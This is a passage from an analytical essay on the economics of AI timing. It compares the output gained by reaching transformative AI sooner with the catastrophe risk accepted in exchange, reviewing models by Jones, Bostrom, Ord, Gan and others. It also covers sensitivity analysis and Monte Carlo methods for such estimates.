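With η at 2, the world would risk a future worth $44 quadrillion to gain $105 trillion, which makes sense only if the extra risk is below about 1 in 420. With η at 1, the limit is about 1 in 80. G is 16 times larger at η = 1, but the limit is only five times higher because log utility (η = 1) also puts a higher value on the future at stake.

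These limits assume that AI would be perfectly safe if it arrived a year later. If it would still be dangerous, waiting also gives everyone another year of life before facing the danger. The next table includes that year.

| Risk if AI arrives a year from now | Extra risk worth accepting to have it today, η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 points | 0.24 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.04 points |
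| 25% | 0.8 points | −0.25 points |

The negative number means that AI is worth having today only if it is at least 0.25 points safer now than it would be in a year. With η at 2 and the risk above about 12 percent, waiting a year is worthwhile even if nobody uses the time to make AI safer.

### How much risk growth can justify

Jones asks what risk would be worth taking to have AI at all. In his simplest model, each year of running an advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. He calls these risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how the answer depends on η. Continuing to run the AI is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 years of consumption, where 10 is the growth rate divided by the risk.

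Today that value is six. With log utility it rises one-for-one with ln c, so it reaches 10 when people are 55 times richer. That takes 40 years, and by then the chance of extinction has reached one in three. With η = 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57 percent higher. The AI should then run for 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the ratio is five, which is below today's value of six, so the AI should not run at all, even with log utility.

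Jones's second model has a single gamble at the start. Without AI, growth is 2 percent, and with η at 2 and a combined discount rate of 2 percent for impatience and mortality, the future is worth 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325 years of consumption. With AI, growth is 10 percent and the future is worth 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 342 years. The largest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/342, or 4.9 percent. The table gives his results for other cases, including a "singularity" in which consumption becomes infinite immediately.

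| Curvature (η) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When η is 2, utility has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption adds little. An ordinary year of life is worth six years of present consumption, and a year with unlimited consumption is worth seven. When η is 1 or below, utility has no ceiling, so any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds that unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a higher η.

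Lower mortality changes the answer far more. In the last two columns, AI halves the yearly death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, so they can offset a large risk of dying now.

All of these percentages are for a choice between AI and no AI. Jones's inputs give a much lower limit when the choice is whether AI arrives one year earlier. With η at 2 and 10 percent growth, the acceptable risk falls from 4.9 percent to 0.19 percent. If AI also halves mortality, it falls from 29 percent to 0.64 percent. Using the 29 percent figure to argue against a one-year pause therefore overstates the acceptable risk by a factor of about 45.

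### Paying for safety with money

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers how much safety is worth. American agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person of about $85,000. Jones notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

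The main calibration makes these assumptions:

- Without any spending, the risk of extinction is 1 percent, and it comes at the end of a ten-year period.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- η is 2, and future generations count for nothing.

Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. When the inputs are varied at random across 10 million simulations, the best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP. In about a third of the simulations, the best policy is to spend nothing, mainly because the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it.

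The 15.8 percent spending rate appears to be much too high for a 1 percent risk. Ten years of spending at that rate would cost about $134,000 per person, while cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The model seems to compare the cost of a ten-year period with the value of life as if the period lasted one year. Correcting this reduces the value of safety relative to its cost by a factor of ten, and the best level of spending in the main case falls to zero.

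The same correction means that the published results apply to a risk ten times as large. The right amount to spend on safety is 15.8 percent of GDP if the risk is 10 percent, and about 8 percent of GDP if the risk is 5 percent. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates of existential risk were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Anyone who accepts those estimates can still conclude, as he does, that the world should spend far more on safety, but the argument no longer works for people who put the risk at 1 percent.

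Jones's case doesn't require concern for people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also argue that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify preventing catastrophes. They add that democratic governments couldn't base policy on the far future, because doing so would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

The economist Justin Wolfers brought the same question to a wider audience in September, in a post titled *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* Five days later, *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (Wolfers 2026) addressed whether America can afford guardrails when so much of its economy depends on AI. Wolfers argues that Americans should get "a little more comfortable with losing that bet". He puts AI investment so far at a year or two of GDP growth, and both the possible benefits and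 the possible disaster at quadrillions or quintillions of dollars. He writes that a loss of trillions for investors has "too few zeros" to matter.

This is a good answer to people who worry about AI shares. It doesn't settle whether to slow down, because the main cost of slowing down is lost output, which Wolfers also counts in quadrillions. The decision depends on how much risk the delay removes, which the post doesn't estimate.

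In a later post, *One Quadrillion Dollars*, Wolfers and Vanek Smith (2026) consider a more modest effect of AI, a permanent 50 percent rise in American productivity. The extra $15 trillion a year is worth about $300 trillion at 5 percent interest. The same calculation for the whole world gives $1.3 quadrillion, but that is the value of having AI at all, not of getting it earlier. If world output jumps by 50 percent once and then grows at its old rate, getting the jump a year earlier is worth 0.33 years of consumption with η at 2 and 0.40 years with η at 1. The break-even risk is 0.1 percent in both cases. People who expect a one-time boost therefore don't need to settle the value of η, which matters only when AI makes people many times richer.

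### Paying for safety with time

Delay is an alternative to spending money on safety research, since it gives researchers longer to work before the most dangerous systems exist. Gan analyzes this option for an AI company's 18-month progression from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts. The AI Futures Project judges that progressing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, defined here as an irreversible loss of human control.

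The danger rises steeply as AI improves. Three quarters of it comes in the last three months, so a pause at the beginning adds little danger, and whatever researchers learn during it protects every later system. In one policy, the company spends a year only on safety research. It then follows its original development schedule a year late and uses all its spare computing power for safety. The chance of catastrophe under this policy is 8 percent. Customers lose all the services they would have received in the first two years, or 13 percent of the value of five years' services.

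Gan reports the two results separately and doesn't put a value on the risk. Under the break-even condition, removing about one percentage point of risk would be enough to justify a year's delay, and the policy removes 67. The policy would meet the condition even if the AI Futures Project is far too pessimistic. If the risk at full speed is only 5 percent and the policy reduces the underlying danger in the same proportion, the risk falls to 0.3 percent, a reduction of 4.7 points.

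The weak point is the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Gan chose its main value to fit another AI Futures Project judgment, that a system of outside safety assessments would reduce the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. The 8 percent result uses a value 31 percent lower, the lowest at which the policy still keeps the monthly danger under its limit. If productivity were 43 percent or more below the main value, no policy could stay under that limit without falling more than a year behind.

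A delay can be worthwhile even if safety research might turn out to be useless. For the delay to be worthwhile with a full-speed risk of 5 percent, the chance that research works as well as in Gan's policy has to be at least 5 percent if η is 2, or 27 percent if η is 1. The threshold is easy to meet when η is 2, but someone with log utility (η = 1), a low estimate of the danger and little faith in safety research could reasonably reject the delay.

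Delay could also increase the risk. Gan's company can wait a year because a rival would need about that long to catch up, but the model doesn't include the rival. If the delay lets a less careful developer take the lead, it raises the risk as well as reducing output.

### The people who die waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, and a sufficiently capable AI might have saved many of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats these deaths as the main harm of delaying superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He takes a person-affecting view, on which only people who already exist count. He does not endorse this as the whole of ethics, and leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

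The first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could stop ageing, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

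When a delay makes AI safer, the limit of 97 percent no longer helps, because people who wait can still have the 1,400 years later. In the version of Bostrom's model without discounting, another year's wait pays if it lowers the risk by more than

m0 × (1 − risk) − m1

where m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. Bostrom sets m0 at 1/40, or 2.5 percent, and m1 at 1/1,400. If the present risk is 20 percent, a year's wait has to remove at least 1.9 points.

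That requirement is probably too demanding, because a constant death rate of 2.5 percent gives the right life expectancy but far too many deaths in the next few years. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.75 percent of the world's population each year. With that figure for m0, a one-year wait has to reduce catastrophe risk by only about 0.5 percentage points. This is close to the limits from the consumption calculation, although the two methods have almost nothing in common.

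Even with the higher death rate, waiting is often best in Bostrom's model. When the starting risk is low, launching immediately is best unless safety research is progressing exceptionally fast. When the risk is higher, the best delay is usually a few years. The delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate-to-slow pace, because a short wait is enough if it improves very fast and waiting achieves little if it hardly improves. Discounting future years at 3 percent lengthens the delay, because it reduces the value of living for centuries. Assuming that life after superintelligence is twice as good shortens the delay.

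Bostrom advises developing the AI quickly, then pausing before deploying it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He assumes that safety research speeds up greatly once researchers can study the actual system, and slows again after they solve the easier problems. Under that assumption, the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years, and it is sometimes worth speeding up development to reach this productive period sooner. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

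Gan's policy puts the extra research at the start instead. The two differ on when safety research works best, and in Gan's scenario it is equally productive throughout. Waiting for the real system is attractive if researchers can learn much more from it than from its predecessors. But waiting leaves less protection against a catastrophe before that system arrives, which a later pause couldn't undo.

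The most common objection in online discussions of Bostrom's paper was that existing people care about more than their own remaining years. They want their children to live and humanity to continue, and some don't want the kind of future that superintelligence would bring. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting, while concern for ageing parents favours going faster. He also argued that governments behave more as if they care about present citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. Both claims are plausible, but neither justifies giving humanity's survival no weight beyond the lives of those now alive. Anyone who gives it some further weight should accept less risk than is optimal in the model.

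Another objection was that some outcomes are worse than death. An AI that obeyed a few powerful people could let them dominate everyone else forever. Such a future would be worse than none, so the loss in the break-even condition would be greater than V and the acceptable risk would be lower. Some readers also thought the paper gave too little attention to other ways of saving lives, such as medicine that slows ageing or preserving the dead at low temperatures for later revival. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a longer wait. In his model, if the death rate before launch fell to the level expected after it, people with a low discount rate would be willing to wait a long time for AI to become very safe.

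The paper also shows that people who are old, ill or poor gain more from an early launch and have less to lose, while waiting does less harm to people who are young and comfortable. An average over everyone hides this difference in interests.

### When the future isn't discounted

The calculations so far give less weight to later years or ignore people who don't yet exist. Some philosophers reject pure time preference and count future people equally, which pushes the break-even risk towards zero. In the example with η at 2, lowering pure time preference from 2 percent to 0.5 percent reduces the break-even risk from 0.24 percent to 0.06 percent, and lowering it to 0.1 percent reduces the risk to 0.013 percent. At 0.1 percent, the gain from an earlier start is almost the same as at 2 percent, but the future that people could lose is worth 20 times as much.

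Bostrom made a version of this argument in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. If humanity could eventually settle other star systems, the energy of their stars could support an enormous number of lives, and every year of delay wastes some of that energy. Reducing the risk of extinction still matters far more than speed, because a delay loses only a small part of the future that extinction would eliminate. Suppose a settled future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable. A year's delay loses one billionth of the total value, while reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth one hundredth of it, so that reduction would justify a delay of up to 10 million years.

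Bostrom therefore gives very different advice about delay in his two papers, because he counts different people in each. If only living people matter, they lose a great deal by waiting, since they will soon be dead. A delay of a few decades loses almost none of the total value if everyone who might ever live matters equally.

Jones finds one exception to the rule that patience favours caution. In his model with infinite consumption and η at 2, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves mortality, but lowers it from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't affect mortality. The model keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and a patient planner puts an immense value on those extra people. When he instead assumes that the population settles at a constant size, doubling life expectancy would justify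 a risk of up to 50 percent. The 91 and 50 percent figures both compare having longer lives with never having them, and someone who waits a decade for safer AI still gets nearly all of that benefit.

Toby Ord's objection concerns G itself. Advancing all progress by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with one at the final quality, but only if humanity's end date is fixed, for example because the sun will burn out. In Forethought's essay on advancing progress, Ord points out that progress could also bring the end forward. If some future invention will destroy humanity soon after its discovery, then reaching every discovery a year sooner also means dying a year sooner. History then loses a year at today's quality and is otherwise unchanged. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears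 one fewer song overall.

Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely. Natural disasters such as asteroid impacts would come at the same time however fast we progressed, while wars, exhausted resources and accumulated bureaucracy might come sooner with faster progress. He stresses that he isn't arguing against progress, only that its value depends on whether it also brings the end forward, which economists rarely ask.

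If life at the end of history is ten times as good as life now, a one-year advance gains the equivalent of nine present years if the end date is fixed, and loses one if the end date moves forward too. The advance is therefore worthwhile on average unless the chance that the end date moves is above 90 percent. Uncertainty about the end date thus favours progress, as long as the advance doesn't also make an early end more likely. Ord's calculation assumes that it doesn't, but this condition is hard to meet for AI.

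Discounting hides the problem, because it gives little weight to the year lost at the end. Ord finds this troubling. If faster progress looks good only because the calculation gives little weight to the people who live last, then faster progress takes from them to benefit people living now.

Faster progress might instead protect humanity. Bostrom notes that superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that the present is dangerous because people can already build such weapons but aren't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth would shorten this dangerous period. Ord is less hopeful about using progress to protect against natural threats, because the natural risk of extinction is already small and progress seems to have created larger risks.

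Earlier AI also differs from the advance in Ord's example, which moves science, institutions and moral norms forward together. When a company trains a powerful model a year sooner, that doesn't automatically move safety research or legislation forward by a year too. Ord uses the term differential progress for advancing some fields relative to others. He suggests that if advancing everything at once would be harmful, it may be best to speed up moral and institutional progress while delaying some technologies. On that view, advancing safety research by a year and advancing AI development by a year could have opposite effects on the length of the future, even if both add to output.

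## Which inputs move the answer most

In the base case, the gain is worth 1.29 years of present output. The table changes one input at a time, and some inputs affect the gain far more than others. Every estimate includes only gains made before AI arrives on the late path.

| Input | Base value | Lower gain (years of output) | Higher gain (years of output) | Higher ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival gap (N) | 5 years | 0.14 at 2.5 years | 14.7 at 10 years | 103 |
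| Takeoff length (T) | 5 years | 0.37 at 15 years | 5.2 with an instant takeoff | 14 |
| Post-arrival growth (g1) | 30% | 0.51 at 15% | 2.7 at 50% | 5.3 |
| Discount rate (r) | 5% | 1.07 at 10% | 1.45 at 2% | 1.4 |
| Baseline growth (g0) | 3% | 1.28 at 4% | 1.30 at 2% | 1.01 |

The gap between the early and late arrival dates matters most, because each added year comes at the end, when the early path is furthest ahead. Lengthening the gap from 5 to 7.5 years quadruples the gain to 5.3. Baseline growth hardly matters, because both paths include it.

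### When the discount rate matters

The discount rate has little effect in the base case because the extra output arrives soon, after 3.8 years on average. Raising the rate from 5 to 10 percent lowers the gain by only 17 percent. As a rule of thumb, each percentage point added to the rate lowers the present value by about 1 percent per year of average wait. If the gain is counted through year 25, the average wait is about 21 years, so the rate matters much more.

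The formula for a permanent rise in growth is the extreme case. The next table assumes baseline growth of 3 percent, growth of 5 percent after AI arrives, and arrival one year earlier.

| Discount rate | Gain, in years of present output | Average wait for the extra output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 20 years |
| 7% | 1.0 | 50 years |
| 6% | 2.0 | 100 years |
| 5.5% | 4.0 | 200 years |

The average wait is 1 / (r − g1), where r is the discount rate and g1 is the growth rate. Halving r − g1 doubles both the wait and the gain.

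The ranking of inputs therefore depends on how the estimator sets up the calculation. Latham-Proença changes one input at a time in the developing-country model, with a fixed 25-year horizon and a welfare measure. Raising the adoption lag from 5 to 20 years only doubles the loss, from CG$3.71 quadrillion to CG$7.57 quadrillion. Raising growth under full automation from 10 to 30 percent more than triples it, from CG$3.17 quadrillion to CG$10.42 quadrillion. Lowering the share of human tasks that machines eventually take over from 100 to 50 percent reduces the loss from CG$6.14 quadrillion to CG$2.28 quadrillion. The length of the delay matters less than in the base case because the horizon doesn't move with it, so a country that waits 20 years has only five years left in which any boost would be counted.

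### Combinations that the table misses

One-at-a-time tests are popular because they are easy to interpret. If only one input changed, it must have caused the change in the result. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, reviewed 131 papers valuing investments that managers can delay, expand or abandon, and found that most relied heavily on these tests.

These tests cover few of the possible combinations of inputs. If the range of each input is one side of a box, with the base case at the centre, changing one input at a time moves straight towards a face of the box and never into a corner. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, point out that every combination reached this way lies inside the largest sphere that fits in the box. That sphere fills about half of the box with three inputs,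 16 percent with the five inputs in the first table, and only 0.25 percent with ten.

That matters because growth compounds, so the effects of the inputs don't simply add up. The table below varies the arrival gap and the takeoff length together and shows the gain, again in years of present output.

| Takeoff | N = 2.5 years | N = 5 years | N = 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 1.03 | 5.2 | 35.7 |
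| 5 years | 0.14 | 1.29 | 14.7 |
| 15 years | 0.05 | 0.37 | 3.4 |

A ten-year gap alone adds 13.4 to the base-case gain of 1.29, and an instant takeoff alone adds 3.9. Together they raise the gain to 35.7, compared with 18.6 if their separate effects were added.

### Inputs that move together

Some combinations of inputs are hard to believe, such as 50 percent growth with a 5 percent discount rate, because fast growth brings high interest rates, as the Ramsey rule implies. With a fixed discount rate, raising post-arrival growth from 15 to 50 percent raises the gain from 0.51 to 2.7. If the discount rate follows growth on the early path (with η at 1 and pure time preference at 0.5 percent), the gain rises only from 0.45 to 1.40.

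In Latham-Proença's model, the takeoff length and the adoption lag are both proportional to the time it takes for machine costs to halve, so their ratio stays the same however fast costs fall. The note therefore calls the combination of a fast takeoff and a long lag "internally strained".

Suppose machine costs halve every 18 months instead of every three years. The takeoff shortens from 15 years to 7.5 and the lag from ten years to five. Putting these values into the note's equations gives:

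| What changes | Welfare cost of the lag |
|---|---|
| Nothing | CG$6.1 quadrillion |
| Only the takeoff, to 7.5 years | CG$8.3 quadrillion |
| Only the lag, to 5 years | CG$3.7 quadrillion |
| Both | CG$4.8 quadrillion |

Faster progress in machines has two effects on the cost that partly cancel in the model, so it produces neither the one-third increase nor the 40 percent cut that the one-at-a-time results suggest.

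The relationship between the arrival gap and the takeoff is less clear when AI itself comes late. Rapid progress in AI research would shorten both, so short gaps would go with fast takeoffs. But a long wait could also make the late takeoff faster. Nobody has data on either effect, so the estimator has to guess, and the guess strongly affects the average.

### Running a simulation

A simulation changes all the inputs at once, thousands of times, to test combinations throughout their ranges. Saltelli and colleagues distinguish uncertainty analysis, which measures how widely the results vary, from sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs responsible for that variation. People often confuse the two, but the estimator must do the uncertainty analysis properly before starting the sensitivity analysis.

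The estimator starts by giving each input a distribution instead of a single value, and these distributions are often lopsided. *Five years after AGI*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about how fast world output will then be growing, had a median answer of 9.3 percent a year in October 2024, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 3.4 to 20.4 percent. Only 25 people had answered, so it is more useful as an illustration than as a forecast. Ten years of growth at 3.4, 9.3 and 20.4 percent would multiply output by 1.4, 2.4 and 6.4 respectively, so compounding makes a lopsided input more lopsided.

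When inputs share a cause, it is better to sample that cause and calculate the inputs from it. For example, a simulation can sample the time machine costs take to halve, then use it to set both the takeoff length and the adoption lag. The discount rate is then δ + ηg, with δ and η sampled separately, so that fast growth is never paired with a low rate by chance.

When two inputs seem related but nobody can write down the cause, the estimator can impose a correlation ρ. Let z_N be a draw from the standard bell curve, and let e be another, independent one. Then

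z_T = ρ × z_N + √(1 − ρ²) × e

is also a bell-curve draw, and its correlation with z_N is ρ. The estimator converts each draw to a percentile and reads off the arrival gap and the takeoff length at those percentiles of their own distributions. If ρ is 0.6 and the arrival gap comes out at its 84th percentile, the takeoff length will typically be near its 73rd. Running the simulation with ρ at 0.6, 0 and −0.6 shows how much depends on the guess.

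The draws should also cover the ranges evenly. Sytsma used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into intervals of equal probability and draws once from each. Kozlova and Yeomans recommend quasi-random sampling, which places each new point in a gap left by earlier ones.

To find out which inputs matter, the usual measure is the share of the variance in the results that would disappear if one knew the input's true value:

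S = Var(average gain for each value of the input) / Var(gain)

This measure has two problems here. The standard ways of estimating it assume that inputs are independent, although Kozlova and Yeomans list newer methods that don't. And when a few results are enormous, they account for nearly all of the variance, so the measure reflects little else. The simplest remedy is taking the logarithm of the gain first. Other measures compare the whole distribution of results with and without the input fixed, but their units are harder to interpret.

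An input's importance also depends on the range it was given. In Sytsma's simulation, the most important input is the number of AI workers that a unit of computing power can run, ahead of the share of output that goes into computing hardware. Sytsma let that number vary a thousandfold. Its rank reflects how little anyone knows about its true value, and a narrower range might have lowered it.

People often can't agree on the distributions, a situation researchers call deep uncertainty. A simulation can still help identify which inputs determine whether the gain passes some threshold. In Monte Carlo filtering, one sorts the runs into those that pass and those that fail, then compares their inputs. Suppose the threshold is one year's output. In the three-by-three table above, every result with a ten-year gap passes, however slow the takeoff, but with a 2.5-year gap only an instant takeoff passes.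 Someone confident of a ten-year gap therefore doesn't need to settle the argument about takeoff speed to judge whether the gain passes this threshold.

### When a few draws make the mean

Treating the nine results in that table as equally likely gives a small simulation with a median of 1.29 and a mean of 6.9. The largest result, 35.7, contributes 58 percent of the mean. The next table shows how the results change when the two inputs are linked, or when the discount rate follows growth.

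| Draws | Median | Mean | Share of the total from the largest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine, r fixed at 5% | 1.29 | 6.9 | 58% |
| Short gaps only with fast takeoffs (three results) | 1.29 | 1.9 | 60% |
| Short gaps only with slow takeoffs (three results) | 1.29 | 12.3 | 96% |
| All nine, r follows growth, η = 1 | 0.91 | 1.9 | 37% |

The guess about correlation changes the mean more than sixfold and leaves the median alone.

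Real simulations behave the same way. If the natural logarithm of the gain is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the mean gain is exp(σ²/2) times the median.

| σ | 95th percentile ÷ 5th | Mean ÷ median | Share of the mean from the top 1% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1.6 | 9% |
| 2 | 720 | 7.4 | 37% |
| 3 | 19,000 | 90 | 75% |

In the bottom row, the largest 1 in 740 draws account for half of the mean. A run of 1,000 draws will contain one or two of these, or none, so two people running the same model could report very different means, though their medians would be close.

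More simulation draws don't always give a better estimate of the mean gain. In the permanent-growth formula with 5 percent growth and a discount rate equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 7 percent, the median gain from reaching transformative AI one year earlier is 2.0 years of output, but the mean is infinite. The gain grows without limit as the discount rate approaches 5 percent, and rates that close are likely enough to make the mean infinite. In a simulation, the average tends to creep upwards as draws are added, so someone who stops early could easily mistake it for an ordinary result.

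In the closest published simulation of earlier arrival, Sytsma estimates the value of AI agents becoming able to copy themselves one year earlier, counting output up to 2045.

| Discount rate | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 5.9 |
| 8% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| 12% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.3 |

The figures are in years of present output. At 5 percent, the 95th percentile is eight times the median and the 5th percentile is a bit less than half of it, so most of the uncertainty is on the high side.

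The median probably overstates the value of earlier AI. Sytsma takes one simulated path and subtracts each year's output from the next year's, which moves the whole economy forward by a year, including its ordinary growth. By the same formula, an economy growing at the model's no-AI rate of 1.8 percent would show a gain of about 0.24 at a 5 percent discount rate. Removing that gain brings the median closer to 0.5 but barely changes the 95th percentile.

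For maximising expected value, the mean is the right number even if it depends on a few large draws, provided that those draws describe possible worlds and a dollar in them is worth as much as a dollar anywhere else. Either condition could fail. The largest draws usually combine decades of fast growth with a low discount rate, and they describe populations so rich that extra output matters little to them. Allowing for this lowers Sytsma's estimate of how much safety or other unmodelled benefits would have to be worth to justify keeping AI as a tool until 2045. The estimate is 2.8 years of output for a planner with little risk aversion, who gives the extreme draws nearly full weight, and 1.2 years for a very risk-averse one.

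A good write-up gives the median, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and the share of the mean that comes from the top 1 percent of draws. If that share is large, it should also describe a few of those draws so that readers can judge whether they are plausible. Saltelli and colleagues note that an honest range may be inconveniently wide, and that modellers are sometimes tempted to understate the uncertainty in their inputs to make the results look better.

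### The published estimates side by side

The last column of this table divides each result by the relevant economy's yearly output. This adjusts for the economies' different sizes, but the estimates still measure different things.

| Estimate | What it compares | What it counts | Result | Years of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold comment | AGI now or in 5–10 years | World output, apparently until the later date | A bit over $100 trillion | 0.8 |
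| Base case | Transformative AI now or in 5 years | World output until the later date | $165 trillion | 1.3 |
| Russell | Human-level AI now or never | Extra world income, forever | $13.5 quadrillion | 177 |
| Sytsma | Self-copying AI agents one year sooner | Output of an advanced economy to 2045 | Median at a 5% discount rate | 0.7 |
| Coefficient Giving | Adoption lag of 9 or 10 years | Developing countries' income over 25 years | $42.6 trillion | 1.9 |
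| McCluskey | Two-year pause with later regulation, or neither | AI revenue to 2040 | $112 trillion | Not output |
| Clancy | US growth of 2.1% or 2% for one year | Income and health, as cash compensation | $1.2 trillion | 0.04 |

The results differ by a factor of more than 4,000 even when expressed in years of output, but most don't contradict each other. Russell's is the largest because it compares having AI with never having it. Getting AI one year sooner is worth 8.4 years of output on his assumptions. Clancy's is the smallest because it values a change in growth of 0.1 percentage points.

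Some of the disagreement comes from different views of what AI does to the economy, which no choice of discount rate or horizon would reconcile. Russell and Sytsma can both be read as valuing the gain from reaching transformative AI one year earlier, but Russell's figure of 8.4 is twelve times Sytsma's 0.7. Russell assumes that AI immediately multiplies world output almost tenfold, while in Sytsma's median run, AI agents add 2.6 percentage points to growth.

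### Reading a new estimate

- Does AI arrive later in the comparison, or never? If later, by how many years?
- Is the figure output, income, company revenue, consumption or welfare, and whose is it?
- In which year does the count stop? If it runs past the later arrival, how much of the total comes from the last five years?
- Do the arrival date and the growth rate describe the same kind of AI?
- Does the discount rate rise when growth does?
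- Is the headline number a mean or a median, and how much of the mean comes from the top 1 percent of draws?
- Does the estimate assume that earlier AI is just as safe?
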